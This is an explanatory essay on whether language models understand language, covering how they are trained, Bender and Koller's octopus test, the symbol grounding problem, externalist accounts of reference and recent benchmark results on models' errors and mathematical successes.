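# Do language models understand? The critique from errors and grounding, and the objection from capabilities

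## What the critics claim and how language models work

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what this training teaches. Critics hold that the models have learned the patterns of language without understanding what they write, and cite mistakes no competent person would make. Those who disagree point to the work the same models can do.

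Both sides can cite OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In January 2026 its Pro version produced the argument behind a proof of Erdős Problem 728, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a second AI system, Aristotle, put the argument into a form that a computer could check. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), this was the first Erdős problem with no known earlier solution that an AI system solved autonomously. Yet GPT-5.2 also gave the wrong answer in Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Of the 53 models, 42 said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed.

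Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, classes the problem among those that were open but minor and were solved with known methods. By November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a major conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. The certificate does not cover how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The source for that is Alpöge himself, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as reported in Mint's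 *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Models still had trouble with simple tasks that same week. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to succeed consistently across a family of closely related prompts.

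### From text to prediction

Developers begin by cutting text into tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) gives a toy example of what a model then does with tokens. He trains one on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens, with one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 tokens of a sentence give the starting position, and each token after that names the next tile to move. A model that continues these sentences correctly produces moves that solve the puzzle, although it has never seen a grid. Much of the dispute about language models is a larger version of the question of whether this model has learned the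 puzzle or only the sentences.

The procedure is the same for ordinary language. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). After the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

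Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and assigns a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "deserved" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6, using natural logarithms; at a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. The back-propagation algorithm calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, affected the penalty, and the training program changes them to make the actual token more probable. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a page of prose takes hundreds of separate predictions.

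In this first stage, pretraining, a token counts as correct only if it came next in the document, whether the document was a physics textbook or a hoax.

### What later training and tools add

After pretraining, a model can continue texts but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training changes this. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, which is still next-token prediction on text. Human raters also compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and further training makes answers of that sort more likely. A rater knows what water is and can notice a false statement about it, but the model receives only a preference between texts. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, also raises the concern that raters may reward answers without promoting truthfulness.

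Training can work without a rater when a machine can test the answer. Tests can check a computer program, and Lean can check a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs for Lean's checker, which rejected faulty attempts until one passed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, does the checking, using basic axioms to look for gaps in the logic. This feedback comes from outside the training documents, but it concerns computations rather than physical things such as rivers or chairs.

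Automatically checked rewards also help to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps partly because each prediction passes only once through a fixed stack of layers, and a complicated question can need more layers than the stack has. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University in which models had to answer two-step prompts, such as one for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily found Stevie Wonder, but the second step failed when that result did not move through the layers quickly enough. A model that first writes down "Stevie Wonder" can read the name back and use the whole stack for the second step.

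Many current models take images as well as text. The system turns a picture into lists of numbers that enter the network alongside the tokens, and training on pictures with accompanying text links the two. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses "LLM" broadly to include models that also process images, code and tool commands. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the name "language model" what a given system has learned from. Models still have trouble with images. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, on questions such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

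A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, lets it act. The harness assembles the prompt, carries out commands the model writes, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results back for the next prediction. Whether a task succeeds can depend on the harness. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 produced a correct one in 44 minutes in a harness that paired a proof generator with a verifier. Liu chose this example to present a system from the same research group, so it does not show how common the effect is. What an agent finds out normally lasts only as long as the text or files that record it, because the model's weights do not change unless developers train it on the results.

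| Stage | What the model works from | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Documents | The next token in the document |
| Imitation of examples | Sample answers | The next token in the sample |
| Human ratings | Its own answers | People's preferences |
| Automatic checks | Its own programs and proofs | Test results, a proof checker |
| Training on images | Pictures with text | The text that belongs to the picture |
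| Tool use by an agent | Search results, program output | The results of its own commands |

Language models learn from text alone during pretraining and when they imitate written examples. Ratings, automatic checks, images and tools add other sources of information, but critics and defenders disagree about whether any of these provide the right kind of contact with the world.

### The six claims

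The critique of language models, in its full form, runs as follows.

1. **Models learn from form without grounding.** Form is the observable side of language, the marks or sounds apart from what they mean. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about; the critics usually mean a connection through perception, action or shared situations.
2. **They have no body.** They lack senses and limbs with which to act on the world and feel the results. People, Mitchell writes in The Yale Review, are "active seekers of information" who intervene in the world and care about the consequences.
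3. **So they do not understand** the language that they take in and produce.
4. **Their characteristic errors show this.** A characteristic error is one that language models make repeatedly and that a person of similar overall skill would seldom make.
5. **So they are limited tools**, useful for some jobs under supervision.
6. **So large hopes or fears about them are misplaced.**

The critic needs a further premise for each of the three uses of "so" in this list. The step from lacking grounding and a body to lacking understanding assumes that understanding requires them. The step from there to "limited tools" assumes that a system without understanding will fail at most work that matters. The last step assumes that a limited tool cannot change very much, which is doubtful given the example of the printing press. Some scholars compare AI systems to the press, markets and bureaucracies, and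 The Yale Review essay notes that they expect AI to transform society, but gradually.

A model can also have either grounding or embodiment without the other. A model with no limbs can receive images from a camera, and engineers can put a model that learned its language from text into a robot.

Critics observe that language models make errors and infer that the models do not understand, but one can accept the observation without the inference. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", but also that a network which learns to predict text accurately is learning a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some part of the world. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate the observation from the inference. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests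 that conceal an impossibility, such as a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models identified the problem and declined in 54.8 per cent of cases. This figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers had selected requests that made a model fail. When a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, it could often state the relevant common sense once the researchers removed the misleading framing. A model can evidently have knowledge and not apply it, though whether such knowledge amounts to understanding is a further question.

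Some arguments against machine understanding would apply even to a system whose answers were faultless. In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test, a creature learns language only by overhearing messages, and in John Searle's Chinese room, a man answers in Chinese by following rules for symbols.

The best-known critics each hold a different selection of the six.

- **Emily Bender**, a linguist, holds the claims about form, understanding, tools and misplaced hopes and fears (1, 3, 5 and 6): the 2021 paper that gave currency to the phrase "stochastic parrots", of which she was a co-author, describes models as combining linguistic forms without reference to meaning, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and Alex Hanna reject both the industry's promises and its talk of doom.
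- **Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, holds that the models lack understanding, that their errors reveal it and that they are unreliable tools (3, 4 and 5), tracing the trouble in 2025 to their failure to build robust models of the world, but he takes the dangers seriously and in 2023 signed an open letter that called for a pause in the largest training runs.
- **Yann LeCun**, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that language is too thin a source (1), and wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on it alone "will never approximate human intelligence", while he places large hopes in machines that learn from other data.
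- **Melanie Mitchell** holds that the models lack bodies and a grounded connection to truth, and that their errors show an intelligence unlike ours (1, 2 and 4), but in her 2026 essay she denies them a humanlike understanding without ruling out every other kind, and treats their effects on society as a serious open question.
- **Alison Gopnik**, a psychologist who studies how children learn, holds a version of the claim about tools (5): with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans she argued in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, and not agents in the making, which leaves room for very large effects.

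Defenders object that errors are weak evidence about what a system can do, since it may fail at a task under some conditions and perform it well under others. They add that anyone who is reassured by the errors is ignoring what the successes imply.

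## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

The best-known defence of the claim that models learn from form without grounding is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 position paper by Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller objected to their field's habit of describing language models as systems that "understand" or "comprehend". They concluded that a system trained only to predict text has no way, even in principle, to learn what the text means. The dispute had started on Twitter two years earlier, and the claim has since caused "debate, and sometimes outright confusion", as Michael (2020) writes in *To Dissect an Octopus*. Defining the terms clears up some of the confusion.

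### Form, meaning and intent

For Bender and Koller, form includes marks, sounds, bytes in a file and the hand movements of a sign language. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window open, and the window is outside language. Intents can also concern abstract or imaginary things, such as a bank account or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

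They define meaning as a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents. M is the subset of E × I containing the pairs (e, i) in which speakers can use e to evoke i. For example, M includes "Open the window!" paired with the wish to have the window open, but not the same words paired with the wish to learn someone's date of birth. Understanding an utterance means recovering the intent i from the expression e.

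Conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context, helps listeners work out what a speaker means. Bender and Koller borrow an example in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". Convention links the name to a French emperor, but the listener has to work out from the situation that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

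Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A system understands language only if it has learned this relation.
3. A system can learn a relation only from data that carry information about both sides of it.
4. The training data of a language model contain only form.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, and does not understand.

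More text makes no difference, on this argument, because it adds only to one side of the relation.

Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings leave open whether a different kind of learner, given far more words than any child hears, could succeed. Television also supplies pictures along with speech, so the studies suggest that children need interaction with people more than something to look at. The argument therefore depends mainly on the thought experiments.

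### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at detecting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. Over time, it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

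O may well succeed as long as A and B keep to their usual small talk, because such messages are mostly social and the replies only have to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be better. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it has noticed that A used similar wording about mangoes and nails, and that B often answered "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller point out that she supplied the reply's meaning herself, because she assumes that anyone who writes to her in English means something by it.

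Finally a bear attacks A. She has a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say O fails here because a useful answer requires an accurate mapping between words and real things.

Bender and Koller add in a parenthesis that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking. This weakens the bear attack as a test of meaning, since an octopus that failed might lack either of those instead. O has also read only the letters of two castaways, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal that people have written about bears. A model could save A by passing on good advice from that text, though Bender and Koller would answer that passing on advice is not the same as understanding it.

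In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave A's request to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then gave it the opening of a story in which a survivalist is about to answer, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and later give the bear all the sticks. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest and run away. GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur near "bear" and "stick", but none of its advice was any use. Bender and Koller attributed this to the model not knowing what the words meant.

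They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once continued without a number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. But by 2022, Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* listed complex quantitative problems among the tasks that models trained to predict text had solved. Published repeats of the bear request with newer models are hard to find, but Opper's car wash question, which most models failed, also asks for practical advice about a physical situation. Developers now usually train their models on more than text prediction, though, so these failures don't show how much models can learn from text prediction alone.

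Bender returned to the theme in 2021 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written with the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper describes a language model as a system that joins up linguistic forms from its training text using statistics about which forms go together, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random, and refers to the way a model draws its next token according to probabilities. Under this definition, a model can combine old forms into sentences nobody has written before, though people often use "stochastic parrot" to say that models merely repeat their training text. The words "without any reference to meaning" restate the conclusion of the 2020 argument, so the definition gives no independent reason to accept that conclusion. The paper deals largely with practical problems: the cost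 of training, hidden biases, and readers who, like A with her catapult, find meaning in fluent text and are deceived by it.

### Clues to meaning inside text

Because the octopus has to reason as well as understand, Bender and Koller also propose a narrower test with the programming language Java. The meaning of a Java program is easier to pin down than that of an English sentence, because it is the function that takes the program's inputs to its outputs. In the test, a language model is trained on all the correctly formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model sees no compiler, the software that translates code so that a machine can run it, and no examples of what any program does. Developers then ask it to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller admit that the test seems "patently unfair" and say that this is the point, since the training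 data contained nothing about how to get from the code to the result.

Colleagues objected that real code does contain such information, because programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check a program's behaviour. A test may set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. This reply is doubtful, because no developer has to tell a model what a test is. Most tests that programmers keep are ones that pass, so a model that predicts code well has to predict the value that a test asserts, and working out the value is a good way to do that.

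Whether such clues are enough is partly a mathematical question. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised learner with better information than any text could provide. It can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the right answer. The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, given only the representations and the context, can determine whether any two expressions have the same value. The researchers call this emulation.

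They first proved that the learner succeeds when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2+6 always equals 8 in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals 2+6. It stops at the first yes, which is the string "8". The search for 4+4 ends at the same string, so the learner gives both expressions the same representation. It can group all expressions correctly in this way without access to the quantities they refer to.

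Success is no longer guaranteed once an expression can change its value with the context, as variables and function names do. The proof uses programs such as this one in Python:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has a specific number in place of n. M is a secret number, the same in all the programs of a given language, and it may be infinite. The learner must determine when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose it queries n = 5, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. Those answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,000,001. When n is 2,000,000, `leq()` is true if M is infinite but false if M is 1,000,001. However many queries the learner makes before it settles on a representation, some finite M larger than every n it queried would have produced the same answers.

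The proof requires perfect accuracy over an unlimited range of numbers. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that a learner that knows an upper limit for n can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of a million, about 20 questions are enough. A person given only the same answers could not settle the unlimited case either. The researchers do not claim to have proved anything about English, but they expect it to be harder than code because the value of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Their two results show that premise 3 allows an in-between case, in which a learner never encounters the things that expressions stand for but still receives information about which expressions stand for the same thing.

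Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask instead how much an utterance reveals about what its speaker intended. Write m for the intended meaning, u for the utterance and c for the context, which covers the surroundings, the people involved and the conversation so far. Then

H(m | u) = H(m | u, c) + I(m; c | u)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning given only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is also known, which is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The last term is the information about the meaning that the context adds. Suppose a Chinese speaker leaves out the pronoun, as the grammar allows, and asks in effect "Have chewing gum?" If this means "Do you have gum?" six times out of ten and "Does she have gum?" the other four, a reader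 who sees only the words can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, regardless of training.

They tested this on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. The speaker had dropped a pronoun in about a fifth of the lines. According to the formula, the best possible accuracy was about 93 per cent. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if the line contained one and otherwise guessed "I", reached 85 per cent. Classifiers that used the internal states of six models did little better, including when the models had been trained on images as well as text. All six models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion weights.

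The limit applies to anyone who sees the line by itself, including a native speaker of Chinese. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot normally receives that as text. Their work therefore gives good support to the idea that listeners need the situation as well as the words to recover an intent, but much less to the idea that a text-trained system is worse placed than a person reading the same page.

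### Meaning as a role among concepts

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, then an AI researcher at DeepMind, dispute the account of meaning behind premise 1. They deny that words get their meaning mainly from reference, the relation between a word and the thing it is about. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything the term could cover, such as stamps made of clear glass or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. They know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. In Piantadosi and Hill's view, the meaning lies in these links between "stamp", "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Because "stamp" was already linked to "payment", nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with a credit card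 when credit cards came into use.

Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. If it is correct, researchers can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or training task.

The examples are weaker objections than they seem. Bender and Koller's definition ties meaning to intents and expressly allows intents about hypothetical worlds, so a word for something impossible is not a counterexample. Piantadosi and Hill make a further point that is more serious because it bears on premise 3. People's concepts produced the text from which models learn, so the text may carry information about those concepts. One side of a relation can be evidence about the other, as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity causes them. Piantadosi and Hill cite a finding that a model trained only on text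 recovered important features of how colours relate to one another. They call the evidence overall a "promising, partial affirmative" and do not claim that models have everything that people mean by words.

They concede, for example, that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They compare it to people who did not know that water is H₂O but still meant something by "water". The comparison helps to show that someone can grasp part of a meaning. It is less convincing as a defence of the octopus, because people who knew no chemistry could still recognise water when they saw it, while the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit.

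### The argument from missing intentions

Even if a model had learned everything about English that text can teach, the sentences it produced might have no meaning of their own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models do not have such intentions.

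To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees an object stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal called a bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a bat used in sport. Everyone around her can see this and assumes she means the sports equipment, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation. The argument then extends to pronouns, words such as "tall", and finally all words, because any string of sounds could belong to any number of possible languages and something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them.

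The intention need not be a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that her concept for the animal led her to speak.

They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this. Tokens often do not match words or other units of meaning. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Models choose each token partly at random. They also write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

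The last reason holds only at the point where text enters the network. As Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, current models then build representations that depend on context, so "play" in "the children play" has a different vector from "play" in "theatrical play". This matters because a model comes close to having an implicit intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, if an internal state that stands for the animal leads it to write "bat". We can't determine whether models have such states from how they split text into tokens, because the answer depends on what happens inside them.

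They would reply that no internal pattern is about anything by itself. They use the word "and" to make this point against conceptual role theory. A logician's table for "and" has the value 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same table describes a circuit that lights a lamp only when two switches are on, so the pattern alone does not determine whether a system is reasoning about truths or controlling a lamp.

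The best answer comes from philosophers who hold that factors outside a speaker's head determine reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen proposed in 2024. In one example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A model's words also come from such a community. Mandelkern and Linzen write that the inputs to models are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

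Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not using the name to refer to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models cannot intend this. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that any such intention would have to be very slight, since ordinary speakers could not describe it, and that they see no clear argument that models lack it. Their position seems strong for names like "Peano", where Lucy has no more information than a model does. It is weaker for "bat" or "she", because the history of use gives these words several meanings and something still has to select one.

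Little would change for users if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant, and learns something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the user supplies ersatz meaning, and accept that people can gain knowledge this way.

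### Beyond text prediction

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings of text. If the training data include something besides the text itself, they write, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. Their examples include photographs, records of conversations that note whether the speakers succeeded, and even reading tests in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. The AI researcher Samuel Bowman later criticised how other researchers cite their paper.

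Premise 4 is therefore false of most current chatbots. Pictures with captions connect words to at least the appearance of things. Ratings indicate whether an answer helped the person who asked. Running code supplies pairs of programs and outputs, which the model in the Java example lacked. Cheng and Cotterell note that developers no longer train the most capable models on text alone, and see this as partly vindicating Bender and Koller's scepticism.

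How much models learn from these additions is less clear. A rating conveys a preference, but not what the person wanted or why one answer failed. Schüle argues that training on human feedback mainly adjusts a model's output and leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. He notes that others disagree. If he is right, the additions do little to supply missing meaning, but the abilities people observe in chatbots come mostly from text. In *Philosophy of understanding*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found it far from obvious that foundation models, a class of large general-purpose systems that includes language models, could ever achieve understanding. They also knew of no definitive reason why future ones could not.

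Bender and Koller's argument is little help in predicting how well even a text-only model will do on tasks that consist of text. They did expect some failures, for example on arithmetic. They also thought that an octopus that had not learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up a conversation, because people always have new things to say. They overlooked the possibility that it could learn general patterns that also fit new messages. And they accepted in advance that success at translation would not refute them. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these became as accurate as systems trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding either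 language. The same could be true of summarising a report or drafting a contract, so someone who wants to know whether a model can do such work has to test it on that work.

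## Grounding: how words connect to things

In 1990, thirty years before the octopus test, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a learner in a similar position, who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of characters with other strings, and looking those up only leads to more characters. Harnad used this example to introduce the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside an AI system could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them.

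He was thinking of programs that handled symbols according to hand-written rules. A well-known example was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1968, which carried out typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks. "Red" and "block" corresponded to features of that world only because Winograd had programmed the connection.

To avoid defining words only by other words, Harnad proposed linking symbols to representations that copy the shapes objects project onto the senses, and to others that keep only the features needed to sort objects into categories, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A learner who can already recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a definition. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad wrote that research on dictionaries suggests as few as 1,000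 starting words, among those that children learn earliest, may be enough to define all the rest.

Harnad expected neural networks to supply the sensory categories. Language models are neural networks, but their basic training gives them text instead of sensory input. Their vectors still differ from the symbols in older programs. Winograd could have used any label for "red" without changing how SHRDLU worked, whereas training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The arrangement of a model's vectors for colour words can therefore come to resemble the arrangement of the colours.

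Resemblance alone does not connect words to things, because one pattern can match many things. For example, the logic table for "and" also describes a lamp that lights only when both of its switches are on. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that language models face a new version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem, with numbers in place of symbols.

### Five kinds of grounding

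Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", for which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings.

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of kicking |
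| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What two speakers take each other to mean | A listener asks a speaker to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | MYCIN, an early medical program, matched symptoms to its stored rules about blood infections |

A model trained on text has relational grounding, and a chatbot that searches a database also has epistemic grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which does not explain how either is about anything in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

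The critics' arguments depend on different kinds of grounding. Harnad's requires sensorimotor grounding. Bender and Koller's requires communicative grounding, since they define meaning by what speakers intend, but their example of the stranded islander also requires referential grounding, a connection between the word "stick" and sticks. Mitchell's complaint that models have no body and no grounded connection to truth involves both sensorimotor and referential grounding. LeCun's objection that language is too thin a source is mainly about how much information text contains, which is separate from reference, since a model could know very little about coconuts and still refer to them.

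Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that sensory data do not guarantee a direct connection between words and things. Millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link "football" to sights, sounds and kicks in great detail, but it would have learned these links from recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model learns from people's writing.

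This is a good objection to anyone who thinks adding pictures or sound solves the problem. It is less effective against Harnad, who now insists that a system must also be able to act on things. In his view, a learner acquires a category by trial and error, doing the right or wrong thing with members of the category and being corrected. The network in the thought experiment has only recordings of other people doing this.

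### Reference through other people's usage

The Peano example comes from a five-step argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023). The argument applies externalism, the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, to language models.

1. People can refer to things that they cannot pick out. Hilary Putnam's example was a speaker who does not know the difference between elms and beeches. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches.
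2. The speaker's community settles the reference. She defers to people who know about trees, and the history of the word also matters. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". They were still referring to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for its own.
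3. New speakers take over the reference along with the word. In Saul Kripke's account, someone first gives a thing its name, and others then pick the name up from one another. This is how the student with the false belief about Peano could still talk about him.
4. Models learn from words that people have used in this way. A model has no access to the history of those words, but neither does the student.
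5. So a lack of contact with things does not by itself prevent a model's words from referring to them.

Words must have the right sort of history to refer to something. If ants happened to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the pattern would not be about Peano, because nobody's use of his name led to it. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the main question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They count the fact that models converse in ordinary ways as some evidence that they do belong.

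One might object that members of a community must be able to draw the usual inferences from a word, for instance that an elm is a tree. Language models can probably do this, since they learn connections between words better than anything else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement that a speaker intend to use the word as others do is a more serious obstacle, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can meet it. Someone might argue that they can't, for example because intending anything requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

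Their argument removes one reason to deny that models' words refer, but does not prove that they do. It is also about the words, not the model, because a word can refer even if whatever produced it does not itself refer to anything.

### A name that the model made up

Inheritance works less easily for a name that has no history. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses such names to test bibliotechnism, its term for Alison Gopnik's view that models are cultural technologies. If bibliotechnism is correct, a model's words can have only derivative reference, which they get from words that people wrote. An accidental photocopy of a page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no beliefs about him.

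This view can also account for new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps entirely new, but it is still meaningful, because the name comes from human texts and the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence. Language models similarly preserve a more general property, intelligibility. They nearly always produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would very probably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

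Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. The name is probably never used for him in the training text, so it cannot have inherited this reference from there.

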